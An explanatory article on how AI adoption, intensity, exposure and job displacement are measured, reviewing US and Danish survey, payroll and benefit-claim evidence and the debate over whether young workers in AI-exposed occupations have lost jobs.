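# Measuring AI Adoption and Whether the Data Miss Job Displacement

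## What is measured when AI use and job loss are measured

AI adoption is the use of artificial intelligence by a firm or a worker. The US Census Bureau has asked firms about it on and off since 2018. Interest rose sharply after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers written requests in ordinary language. Economists now want to know how widely such tools are used at work and whether they have caused people to lose work.

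Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, estimated that about 41 percent of American workers used generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs in November 2025. Yet most studies that look for a matching fall in employment have found no clear one, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* AI may have displaced few workers, or it may have displaced more than the surveys and records can show. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where many separate surveys each cover part of the question, and from Denmark, where researchers can match survey answers to tax records for the same people.

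### From a tool to a lost job

Several things have to happen before a chatbot removes a job. The tool first has to be available at a price somebody will pay. A firm or a worker then adopts it and uses it for some share of the work. That use changes tasks. For example, an accountant who used to write letters to clients now corrects drafts. The employer has reason to hire fewer people, cut hours, hold down pay or dismiss staff only after these changes.

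The steps from AI use to job loss can stop at any point. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially relevant, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Of the chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their jobs. Some also reported entirely new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot produced, and new tasks can add to the labour an employer needs.

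### Adoption, intensity, exposure and displacement

A hypothetical accounting firm with twelve employees illustrates how four terms differ. All twelve have tried a chatbot at work, and two use it for about two hours every day. The partners have dismissed nobody, but they dropped a plan to hire a trainee because the two regular users now get through the routine bookkeeping.

Adoption is a yes-or-no measure, and its value depends on the question. The firm counts as an adopter if the question is whether it uses AI. Among its staff, the rate is 100 percent if the question is whether they have ever used a chatbot for work, and 17 percent if it is whether they use one daily. The American figures vary in the same way. In the survey behind Allen's 41 percent, 35 percent of workers had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it daily.

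The adoption rate also depends on whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its number of workers, which gives an employment-weighted rate. Firms with 250 or more workers make up 0.9 percent of American firms but 56 percent of employment, and they adopt AI more than smaller firms do. Allen reports that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 78 percent of the workforce was employed at firms that had. The two figures come from different surveys with different questions, but weighting probably explains much of the gap.

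Adoption intensity is the amount of use. In the accounting firm, two people each use the chatbot for two hours a day, which is 4 of the 96 hours that twelve people work in an eight-hour day, or about 4 percent. This figure is a better guide to how much labour the chatbot could have replaced than the 100 percent figure, but it is still rough because an hour with a chatbot may save three hours of work or none.

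AI exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up the tasks of an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it. Accountants at a firm where nobody has used a chatbot have the same exposure as accountants at a firm that uses one. Researchers usually start from O\*NET, a database of tasks and skills for more than 900 occupations that the US Labor Department sponsors, and judge the tasks one by one or have a language model judge them. Some of the data are sparse or old. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes an average sample of 71 observations per occupation and some data from as far back as 2006.

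Exposure to AI often differs from actual use. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of either. A high exposure score also does not predict job loss. Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* treats exposure as a signal of where effects are likely to emerge first.

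Displacement is work that employers would pay people to do if AI didn't exist, but now pay nobody to do. It includes layoffs, hires never made, and hours cut. In the accounting firm, displacement amounts to one trainee's job.

Official statistics define displacement more narrowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts employees aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their workplace closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the employer abolished their position or shift. The total for 2023 to 2025 was 7.4 million, up from 6.3 million for 2021 to 2023. The accounting firm adds nothing to this total, because the person who would have become the trainee has not lost a job. The number of AI cases within the total is unknown, because AI is not among the reasons that respondents can choose.

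### Four kinds of instrument

Firm surveys, worker surveys, job postings and administrative records each cover part of the chain from AI use to job loss. Administrative records are data produced by running a tax, benefit or payroll system. The main American firm survey is the Census Bureau's fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Among worker surveys, the Real-Time Population Survey, which university economists run, has asked about generative AI since 2024. The details below draw on Beech and on Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*.

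| Instrument | Who answers or records | What it counts | How often | How late | Link of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm surveys (BTOS) | Someone at the firm | Firms that use AI | Every two weeks | Under a month | Adoption |
| Worker surveys (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers | People who use AI, how much and for what | Quarterly | Varies | Adoption, intensity, tasks |
| Job postings (National Labor Exchange) | Employers, in online advertisements | Vacancies, and skills employers ask for | Daily | Almost at once | Hiring |
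| Administrative records (payroll data, state wage records) | Payroll companies, government offices | Jobs and pay, sometimes hours | Monthly or quarterly | About six weeks to nine months | Headcount, pay, hours |

BTOS results come out quickly, but the survey's regular AI questions are yes-or-no, and only 10 to 15 percent of the firms that receive it respond. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey has room for more detailed questions and reaches at least 300,000 firms, but it includes AI only in some years, and the answers are about two years old when they are published.

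Survey results also depend on who answers. Workers know what they do, although some use AI inside other software without realising it. They are unlikely to know why their employer stopped hiring. The government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, has no question about AI. Its sample of about 60,000 households is also too small to study a group such as programmers aged 22 to 25, as Goldschlag points out.

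Administrative records are large enough for such groups, but they also have gaps. American wage records, which employers file with the states every quarter, mostly lack occupations, so researchers usually can't tell a bookkeeper from a receptionist at the same firm. Data from ADP, a payroll company, include occupations but cover only ADP's clients.

The most serious gap is the lack of a link between the measures in the table. The Census Bureau holds both the BTOS answers and the wage records but does not link them, and Beech considers it nearly impossible at present to connect a firm's AI adoption with what happened to its workers. American researchers therefore tend to use exposure as a stand-in for adoption, checking whether employment has fallen in the occupations with the highest exposure scores. Any fall may be due to AI or to something else that sets those occupations apart, such as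 remote work or over-hiring during the pandemic.

Denmark is the exception. Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, can send a survey to every resident's digital mailbox, and Humlum and Vestergaard used this to invite 115,000 workers drawn from official registers. They could then match each answer to monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation. The study measures most of the steps from AI use to job loss for the same people, but only in 11 occupations and up to December 2024.

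### Estimating what would have happened without AI

The accounting firm's traineeship counts as missing only if the firm would have offered it without the chatbot. Nobody can observe what the firm would have done, so economists use a comparison group instead. In a difference-in-differences study, they compare how an outcome changed for adopters with how it changed for non-adopters over the same period.

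In a hypothetical example, two groups of firms each employ 1,000 workers in total at the end of 2022, and only one group then adopts AI. Two years later, the adopters employ 1,030 people and the non-adopters 1,050. Headcount has risen in both groups, so a simple count would show no loss. The difference-in-differences is 30 minus 50, or 20 fewer jobs per 1,000. Calling those 20 jobs displacement assumes that the adopters would also have grown by 50 without AI.

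Data from earlier years can show whether the gap between the two groups began before AI arrived. The path an outcome was following before then is called its pre-trend. If both groups grew by 50 per 1,000 between 2020 and 2022, the gap is new. If the adopters were already falling behind by 20 every two years, the pre-trend accounts for the whole gap. This problem appears in research described by Brookings, in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

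The 20 jobs are also an estimate from a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much such estimates vary by chance. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains, there is about a 90 percent chance that a sample estimate lies within 1.6 standard errors of the true value. Suppose the standard error here is 15 jobs per 1,000. Then 1.6 times 15 is 24, and the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 44 jobs to a gain of 4. (Many academic papers use 95 percent, which makes the interval about a fifth wider.)

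Because that interval contains zero, the estimate is a null result, meaning that it can't be distinguished from no effect. This doesn't show that AI eliminated no jobs. The interval excludes losses above 44 per 1,000, but smaller losses remain possible. With a larger sample and a standard error of 5, the same estimate would have an interval from 12 to 28 lost jobs, which excludes zero. The width of the interval therefore matters as much as whether it contains zero. Humlum and Vestergaard report null results for earnings and hours with intervals narrow enough to exclude average effects larger than 2 percent.

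A comparison can be faulty even when its interval is narrow. Suppose the researchers misclassify a fifth of the firms in each group, perhaps because whoever filled in the form did not know what colleagues were using. The adopters now appear to grow by 34 per 1,000 and the non-adopters by 46, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 12, an effect economists call attenuation.

The comparison is also wrong if AI takes work from both groups, as it might if clients of every accounting firm started doing simple bookkeeping themselves with a chatbot. If both groups would have grown by 60 jobs per 1,000 without AI, the adopters have lost 30 and the non-adopters 10, but the comparison still shows a loss of only 20. The subtraction cancels out the loss that the two groups share, which is known as the missing intercept.

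Comparing adopting and non-adopting firms can also overstate job loss. If ten people leave the adopting firms and the non-adopting firms hire them, the employment gap between the two groups widens by 20 although nobody is out of work. Meng and Chen warn of the same distortion when displaced workers move into less exposed occupations.

### Three positions on the evidence

Some economists think employment has changed little so far. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find that tasks have changed considerably, but earnings and hours have barely moved. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reaches a similar conclusion about the United States using economy-wide data, but acknowledges that its method could miss "a small fire starting on the stove".

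Others think displacement may have begun in a narrow group. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen agree that there is no economy-wide displacement. But they find in ADP's payroll data that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen well behind that of their peers, mainly because employers hire fewer of them. They call the pattern descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

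The remaining position is that the measures would not detect job displacement even if it were as large as current AI use makes plausible. Meng and Chen start from survey estimates that generative AI saved American workers between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of their hours, then ask how much employment would fall if every saved hour turned into lower employment. Under their main assumptions, a decline of that size would still lie within the confidence intervals of both household-survey comparisons they re-estimated.

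## The view that AI has so far displaced few workers

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard have data on which workers use chatbots and which employers encourage it. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, hours and pay had changed no differently at workplaces that adopted chatbots than at other workplaces. If chatbots were replacing labour on a large scale, a difference should have appeared. American employment data and a survey of executives in four countries also support this view, but less directly.

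### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which a chatbot could save time on at least one typical task, including office clerks, journalists, lawyers and customer support staff. They invited staff in these occupations at randomly chosen workplaces to take a survey, and received 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Denmark suits the question because an employer who wanted fewer staff could have acted quickly. Hiring and firing cost about as little there as in the United States, and most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employer every year.

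The study also relies on employers being alike except in their approach to chatbots. About 43 percent of the workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21 percent said it was allowed, and 6 percent said it was forbidden. A firm's recorded characteristics, including its age, size and productivity, explain only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Unrecorded differences, such as the quality of management, may still matter.

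Chatbot use was much higher where employers encouraged it. Among workers whose employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had tried a chatbot at work and 28 percent used one daily, compared with 41 percent and 7 percent where employers did nothing.

Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect of chatbot use on earnings, hourly wages or hours. Chatbot users do earn more than comparable workers who neither use chatbots nor have an employer who encourages their use. The gap is about 9 percent for users with encouragement and 4 percent for users without it, but it existed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the study subtracts that earlier gap.

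An average could hide large effects on the heaviest users, so they repeated the comparison for people who used chatbots every day, people who had started by late 2023, and people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use. None of these groups showed a detectable change in earnings. Neither did any of the 11 occupations on its own, although the confidence intervals for single occupations are wider.

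The results for individual workers provide little evidence about lost jobs, because everyone in the sample was still working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. Someone who lost a job to a chatbot in 2023 and left the occupation would not be in the sample. Humlum and Vestergaard address this problem with records of whole workplaces. Total hours changed about as much at workplaces that encourage chatbots as at other workplaces, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2 percent. The researchers also tracked everyone who had worked at the encouraging workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left, and found that their hours did not fall relative to those of workers elsewhere. The accounting firm's decision not to hire a trainee would affect total hours but not this second measure, which covers only people who already worked there.

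A separate test covered young workers, because early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in both Denmark and the United States. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 8 percent of employment in the Danish occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. At workplaces that encourage chatbots, the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than 0.33 points. Since these workplaces account for about 43 percent of the total, their adoption of chatbots can explain at most 0.43 times 0.33, or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline. This ceiling assumes that the other workplaces did not cut back on young staff because of AI. The workplace finding is also disputed, since the Danish central bank has reached a contrary result for firms that adopt AI.

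### Whether the study could have detected an effect

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the earnings of future chatbot users were already growing slightly faster than those of non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this pre-trend matters little because the difference in growth did not change after the release.

The 2 percent limit on earnings effects comes from estimates that subtract a separate trend for users. This adjustment can also remove part of a real effect if the effect builds up slowly. The month-by-month estimates, which don't make this adjustment, rule out only changes larger than 3 percent.

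The study did find one change in the administrative records after ChatGPT arrived, with chatbot users becoming more likely than non-users to change occupation. By December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation exceeded non-users' by about 4 percent of a full-time job. The two groups had followed the same path before November 2022. The pattern is clearest in IT support, which people can enter without a formal qualification, and absent among teachers and accountants. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few switched to raise the average for all users.

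Humlum and Vestergaard take this as evidence that their method can find effects where they exist. The data are precise enough to detect a shift of that size. It is less clear whether chatbots caused the shift because, as the researchers acknowledge, people who are new to an occupation may simply find a chatbot more useful. The trend adjustment reduces the estimate from about 4 percent to 1.3 percent, partly because it absorbs some of the gradual increase. It could shrink a slowly growing effect on earnings in the same way.

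A harder problem is the missing intercept, meaning any loss that users and non-users share. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of it at several levels. Non-users at workplaces that encourage chatbots fared about the same as non-users elsewhere. The 11 occupations' combined share of all hours and earnings in Denmark also stayed at about 20 percent. This is the most direct check on shared job losses, but it is coarse. If the 11 occupations lost 2 percent of their hours and the rest of the economy lost none, their share would fall only from 20 to 19.7 percent.

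They also used a model of supply and demand to estimate what the comparison leaves out. In the model, the change in pay at firms that don't encourage chatbots depends on how chatbot use affects users' earnings and how encouragement affects a workplace's employment, both of which the study measures. The weight on each effect reflects how strongly customers respond to prices. If both effects are close to zero, so is the change in pay under any reasonable weights.

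This argument depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, chatbots raise output only when an employee uses one, so it leaves out clients who stop paying an accountant and ask a chatbot instead. The model also holds total employment in the sector fixed, so it can estimate a fall in pay across the sector but not a fall in the total number of jobs.

The workers' own answers fit the null result, with 97.7 percent of chatbot users and 99.5 percent of non-users saying that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Most people would notice a pay cut, but they might not know if their employer had decided not to advertise a vacancy.

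Employers may also have stopped hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, whether or not they use it now. Humlum and Vestergaard say such hiring freezes may explain the fall in early-career jobs. If workplaces that used chatbots and those that didn't both froze hiring, comparing them would miss the lost jobs. The study is therefore much better evidence that using chatbots did not reduce employment at the workplaces that used them than that AI had no effect on Danish employment.

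Low participation is a smaller concern. About 22 percent of the people invited gave complete answers that the researchers could match to the records. Respondents were about three years older on average than the population they came from, but similar in sex and earnings. The researchers also randomly varied the prize people could win for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes brought in more respondents, and the extra respondents reported much the same chatbot use as the others. That makes it less likely that the people who didn't respond were very different.

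### What changed inside the jobs

About 8 percent of chatbot users whose employers had taken no action on chatbots reported entirely new tasks because of them. The share was about twice as high where employers encouraged chatbot use. Around 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as a first draft of marketing copy, and 35 percent involved checking output or making sure people followed the rules. Most of the rest involved fitting chatbots into existing ways of working. Some of the new work fell on people who had never used a chatbot. One in ten teachers in this group reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

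A central piece of evidence for this view is that 85 percent of users moved the time they saved with chatbots to other tasks, which suggests that employers kept the labour that chatbots freed. Fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure, and about 30 percent spent more time on the task that the chatbot had sped up.

However, AI can displace workers even when its users spend the time they save on other tasks. In the accounting firm, the two regular users spent their saved hours on bookkeeping that the trainee would otherwise have done. They would truthfully report moving on to other tasks, and the firm would still employ one person fewer than it had planned. The survey answers don't distinguish this case from one in which the extra work would never have been done. The records of total hours at each workplace are better evidence on that point.

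Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that researchers need both administrative records and surveys. Administrative records miss changes inside jobs, while surveys alone can exaggerate AI's importance because the time workers say they save doesn't always change pay or employment.

### What executives say about their own firms

The Danish records end in December 2024, when chatbots were less capable than they are now. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent surveys, which put the same questions to executives at almost 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Central banks or regional Federal Reserve staff run three of the four surveys, and in the American and British ones each respondent's position is confirmed by telephone.

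More than 90 percent of the executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the previous three years. The share was 95 percent in Germany, 89 percent in both the United States and Britain, and 81 percent in Australia. The overall figure is above 90 percent because about 2,500 of the firms were in Germany.

Some accounts of the survey cite a figure of "over 80%", which comes from the summary of the paper's first version. In the main text of that version, Yotzov and colleagues already reported that more than 90 percent of firms saw no effect on employment and 89 percent saw none on productivity. The summary of the March 2026 revision gives the figure as "nine-in-ten". The lower figure may be the share of firms that reported no effect on either outcome, which the two separate results imply is between about 79 and 89 percent.

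Executives chose among five options for AI's effect on employment, from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent. To estimate the average effect, Yotzov and colleagues counted changes of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent and smaller ones as 2.5 percent. By this estimate, AI had lowered employment by 0.09 percent at American firms, or about nine jobs in every 10,000, and by 0.14 percent at British ones. It had raised employment by 0.07 percent in Germany and 0.32 percent in Australia. The average across all firms was essentially zero.

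In the American and British surveys, these executives' forecasts of employment over the coming year have closely matched what happened. But judging what headcount would have been without AI is harder than predicting headcount, and there is no record to check those judgments against. An executive whose firm lost half a percent of its jobs to AI might reasonably choose "no impact". The survey is still good evidence that few employers have knowingly made large cuts because of AI. The executives expect a larger effect over the next three years, with AI lowering employment by 0.7 percent.

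### The mix of American jobs

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, regularly updates an analysis of how workers across the United States are spread among occupations. Its researchers reason, in the article for Brookings, that large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk.

The Budget Lab measures change in the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. If 50 percent of workers are clerks, 30 percent are carers and 20 percent are builders, and the shares later become 47, 32 and 21 percent, the differences are 3, 2 and 1 points. Half their sum is 3, so 3 percent of workers would have to change occupation. The researchers compare the change since ChatGPT's release with the change during the spread of computers in the 1980s and of the internet in the 1990s.

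In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, and that the acceleration began before AI was widely used, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* likewise describes a pace of change close to that of earlier technologies. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

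The index would miss some kinds of displacement. It depends only on each occupation's share of the total, so it would not change if every occupation shrank by the same percentage or if employers replaced young programmers with older ones. A pace of change similar to that of the computer era would also be compatible with some displacement, since computers eliminated many typing jobs. The analysis is strongest as evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the American labour market.

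Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that many commentators expect AI to affect first. They used the US government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They argue that this may be the first year in which AI use at work was widespread enough for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree.

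The official unemployment rate excludes graduates who have given up looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not searching for one. Including them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate still did not increase significantly in 2026. Their evidence is the most recent for this view, though it covers a single summer and a small group in the household survey.

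### Why AI use could spread before jobs disappear

If AI has spread quickly but changed employment little, one explanation is that firms reorganise work before they change the number of people they employ. Training staff, setting rules, checking what the chatbot produces and connecting it to other systems all take labour, and the benefits come later. Economists call this path a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity stays flat or dips before it rises. Humlum and Vestergaard conjecture that the Danish workplaces they studied may be in the early part of such a curve, and the new checking and integration tasks fit this explanation.

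The other explanation is that demand can grow along with productivity. Suppose 100 accountants become 10 percent more productive, so that 91 could do the work that used to take 100. If their firm lowers its prices and clients buy 10 percent more accounting, it still needs all 100. If clients buy only 5 percent more, it needs about 95, and if they buy 20 percent more, it needs about 109. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices or better service.

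Former government economists have given examples on both sides. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, thinks a team of about 10 with AI could do much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said AI tools he had built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists.

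So far, demand has not had to grow much to protect jobs. Executives in the four-country survey put the average productivity gain from AI over three years at 0.29 percent, so a firm with an average gain needs only about 0.3 percent more sales to keep its whole staff busy. Humlum and Vestergaard could not determine whether chatbots raised sales at the Danish workplaces, because the company accounts available to them end in 2022.

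## The view that displacement has begun among young workers

If employers respond to AI by leaving jobs unfilled, as the accounting firm did, the people affected are mostly those looking for a first job. They are too few to change national employment figures much, so a study needs a very large dataset to find them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP payroll data to follow young workers month by month. The August 2026 revision includes data up to June of that year.

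### Matching payroll records to exposure scores

ADP runs the payroll of firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only full-time workers under 70 at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. A smaller panel goes back to January 2018, which lets them examine pre-trends.

ADP sorts jobs into more than 7,000 standard titles and assigns each title a government occupation code. The researchers use these codes to match jobs to the exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The scores are based on a language model's ratings of how far AI could help with each task in O\*NET, and people checked those ratings.

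The researchers then rank the occupations by score and divide them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides. Chief executives are also in the most exposed fifth, although few people expect chatbots to replace them soon.

Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth had 38 percent of the workers and the least exposed had 6 percent, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The lab updates the main results every month.

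### The 19 percent shortfall

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). There is no comparable gap among older workers.

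About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs. If some young people who couldn't find office work took those jobs instead, the gap overstates how many are out of work. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. Exposed occupations accounted for 57 percent of the age group's jobs in 2022, so their decline reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percent, and growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4 percent. Employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent.

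The shortfall is also small compared with the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford lab's version of the sample. If 57 percent of those jobs were in exposed occupations, and 21 are missing for every 100, the missing jobs amount to about 0.9 percent of all employment in the sample. Total employment in the panel rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. A large gap among young workers is therefore compatible with the researchers' other main finding, that displacement has not been widespread.

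The shortfall has grown from 15 percent in July 2025. It comes from hiring, which has fallen behind in exposed occupations. Young workers have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. This is what one would expect if firms were cancelling traineeships rather than dismissing junior staff.

Young workers' base salaries followed similar paths regardless of how exposed their occupations were to AI, and so did the starting salaries of new hires. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, so total pay may have changed in ways they don't show.

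The most specific evidence pointing to AI comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic separates conversations in which users hand over a whole task, such as formatting a document, from those in which they work on it with the chatbot, for example by improving a draft over several rounds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of tasks handed over was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations). The difference was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point above 50. Young workers' employment showed no such pattern in occupations with more joint work with the chatbot.

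The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Both patterns are consistent with AI replacing junior work, but neither rules out another cause. States with heavy AI use may have different industries, for instance, and jobs whose tasks are easy to hand to a chatbot may also be easy to cut for other reasons.

### Why the main estimate changed

The original 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* led with a decline of 13 percent, which an update raised to 16 percent. Both figures came from a regression, a statistical method for comparing groups while holding other factors fixed. It compared young people in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, which removed the effect of, for example, a firm stopping all hiring because its sales had fallen. The 19 percent figure is not adjusted in this way.

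Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. The regression results had also become less stable. For the revision, the researchers improved the matching of occupation codes and filled in some missing job titles. Under the 2025 rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (close to percentages at this size) and is no longer distinguishable from zero. In the next most exposed fifth, it grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points and remains statistically significant. Under looser rules that include more firms, the declines are 6.8 and 11.3 log points, respectively, and both are significant.

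The within-firm results therefore still point to a decline, but its size depends on choices about the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The comparable figures are 15 and 19 percent, so the sequence of 13, 16 and 19 percent does not show steady growth in one measure.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they controlled for changes at each firm. They concluded that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

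### Declines that began before ChatGPT

That reply was directed at, among others, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google. *Looking for the Ladder*, their paper, argues that the decline came too early for AI to be the main cause. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Few employers could have tested the technology, reorganised their work and cut their hiring by that June, and OpenAI didn't launch a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until August. Job advertisements in exposed occupations had also been falling since spring 2022.

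Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a similar conclusion from unemployment benefit records from 2015 to October 2025. For each state and broad group of occupations, they divide the number of people claiming benefits by the number employed. People in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than people in occupations such as construction. This gap began to narrow in early 2022, and claims in the most exposed occupations levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster.

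Benefit records are a weak test of the payroll findings, however. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim benefits, so a fall in hiring could leave the number of claims unchanged. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and also examine 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the most exposed jobs, and the shortfall appeared months before ChatGPT's release. The same classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the market for graduates had weakened more generally.

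Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond with their longer panel. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose during the pandemic to about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. By November 2022 it had returned to roughly that level, and it has since fallen another 17 points. If the decline were only a correction after a hiring boom, it should have stopped when relative employment returned to its earlier level.

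This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline was a correction, but it does not identify the cause of the remaining 17 points. Whatever was pulling employment down before November 2022 may have continued afterward. Frank and colleagues note that the gap widened gradually rather than suddenly when ChatGPT appeared, which they consider consistent with an earlier origin. Gradual widening would also be consistent with AI, because the tools improved and spread over several years, so the timing of ChatGPT's release does not settle the question.

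### Interest rates, remote work and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations by measuring how much of the gap remains between occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
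|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Scope for remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals in the last two rows include zero. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference, so a slump in hiring programmers does not fully explain the pattern.

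Iscenko and Curto Millet favor interest rates as the explanation. The US central bank began raising them in March 2022, just as job advertisements in exposed occupations started to fall. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. The two economists regard these industries as especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

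They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a decline specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks from 400 to 300, a fall of 25 percent, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 31 to 34 stays the same size because workers turning 31 replace those turning 35.

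This example weakens the argument that AI must be responsible because only young workers are affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same divergence appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that do not require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less exposed jobs differ less in how much they depend on new entrants, so a general hiring freeze should produce little gap between them.

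They point out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. As the table shows, holding interest-rate sensitivity fixed hardly changes the gap. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may be a poor guide to how the 2022 rate increases affected office workers.

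Frank and colleagues find a larger role for interest rates. Once their model allows exposed occupations to respond differently to rates, the period after ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more about benefit claims. But the payroll gap kept widening long after rates had begun to fall. Interest rates are therefore a plausible explanation for why the decline began, but a less convincing one for why it continued into 2026.

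Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose remote work, rather than AI, as the explanation. They use data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that researchers have blamed AI too soon, because people can often do the jobs exposed to AI from home. Employers may be less willing to hire beginners they can't train in person.

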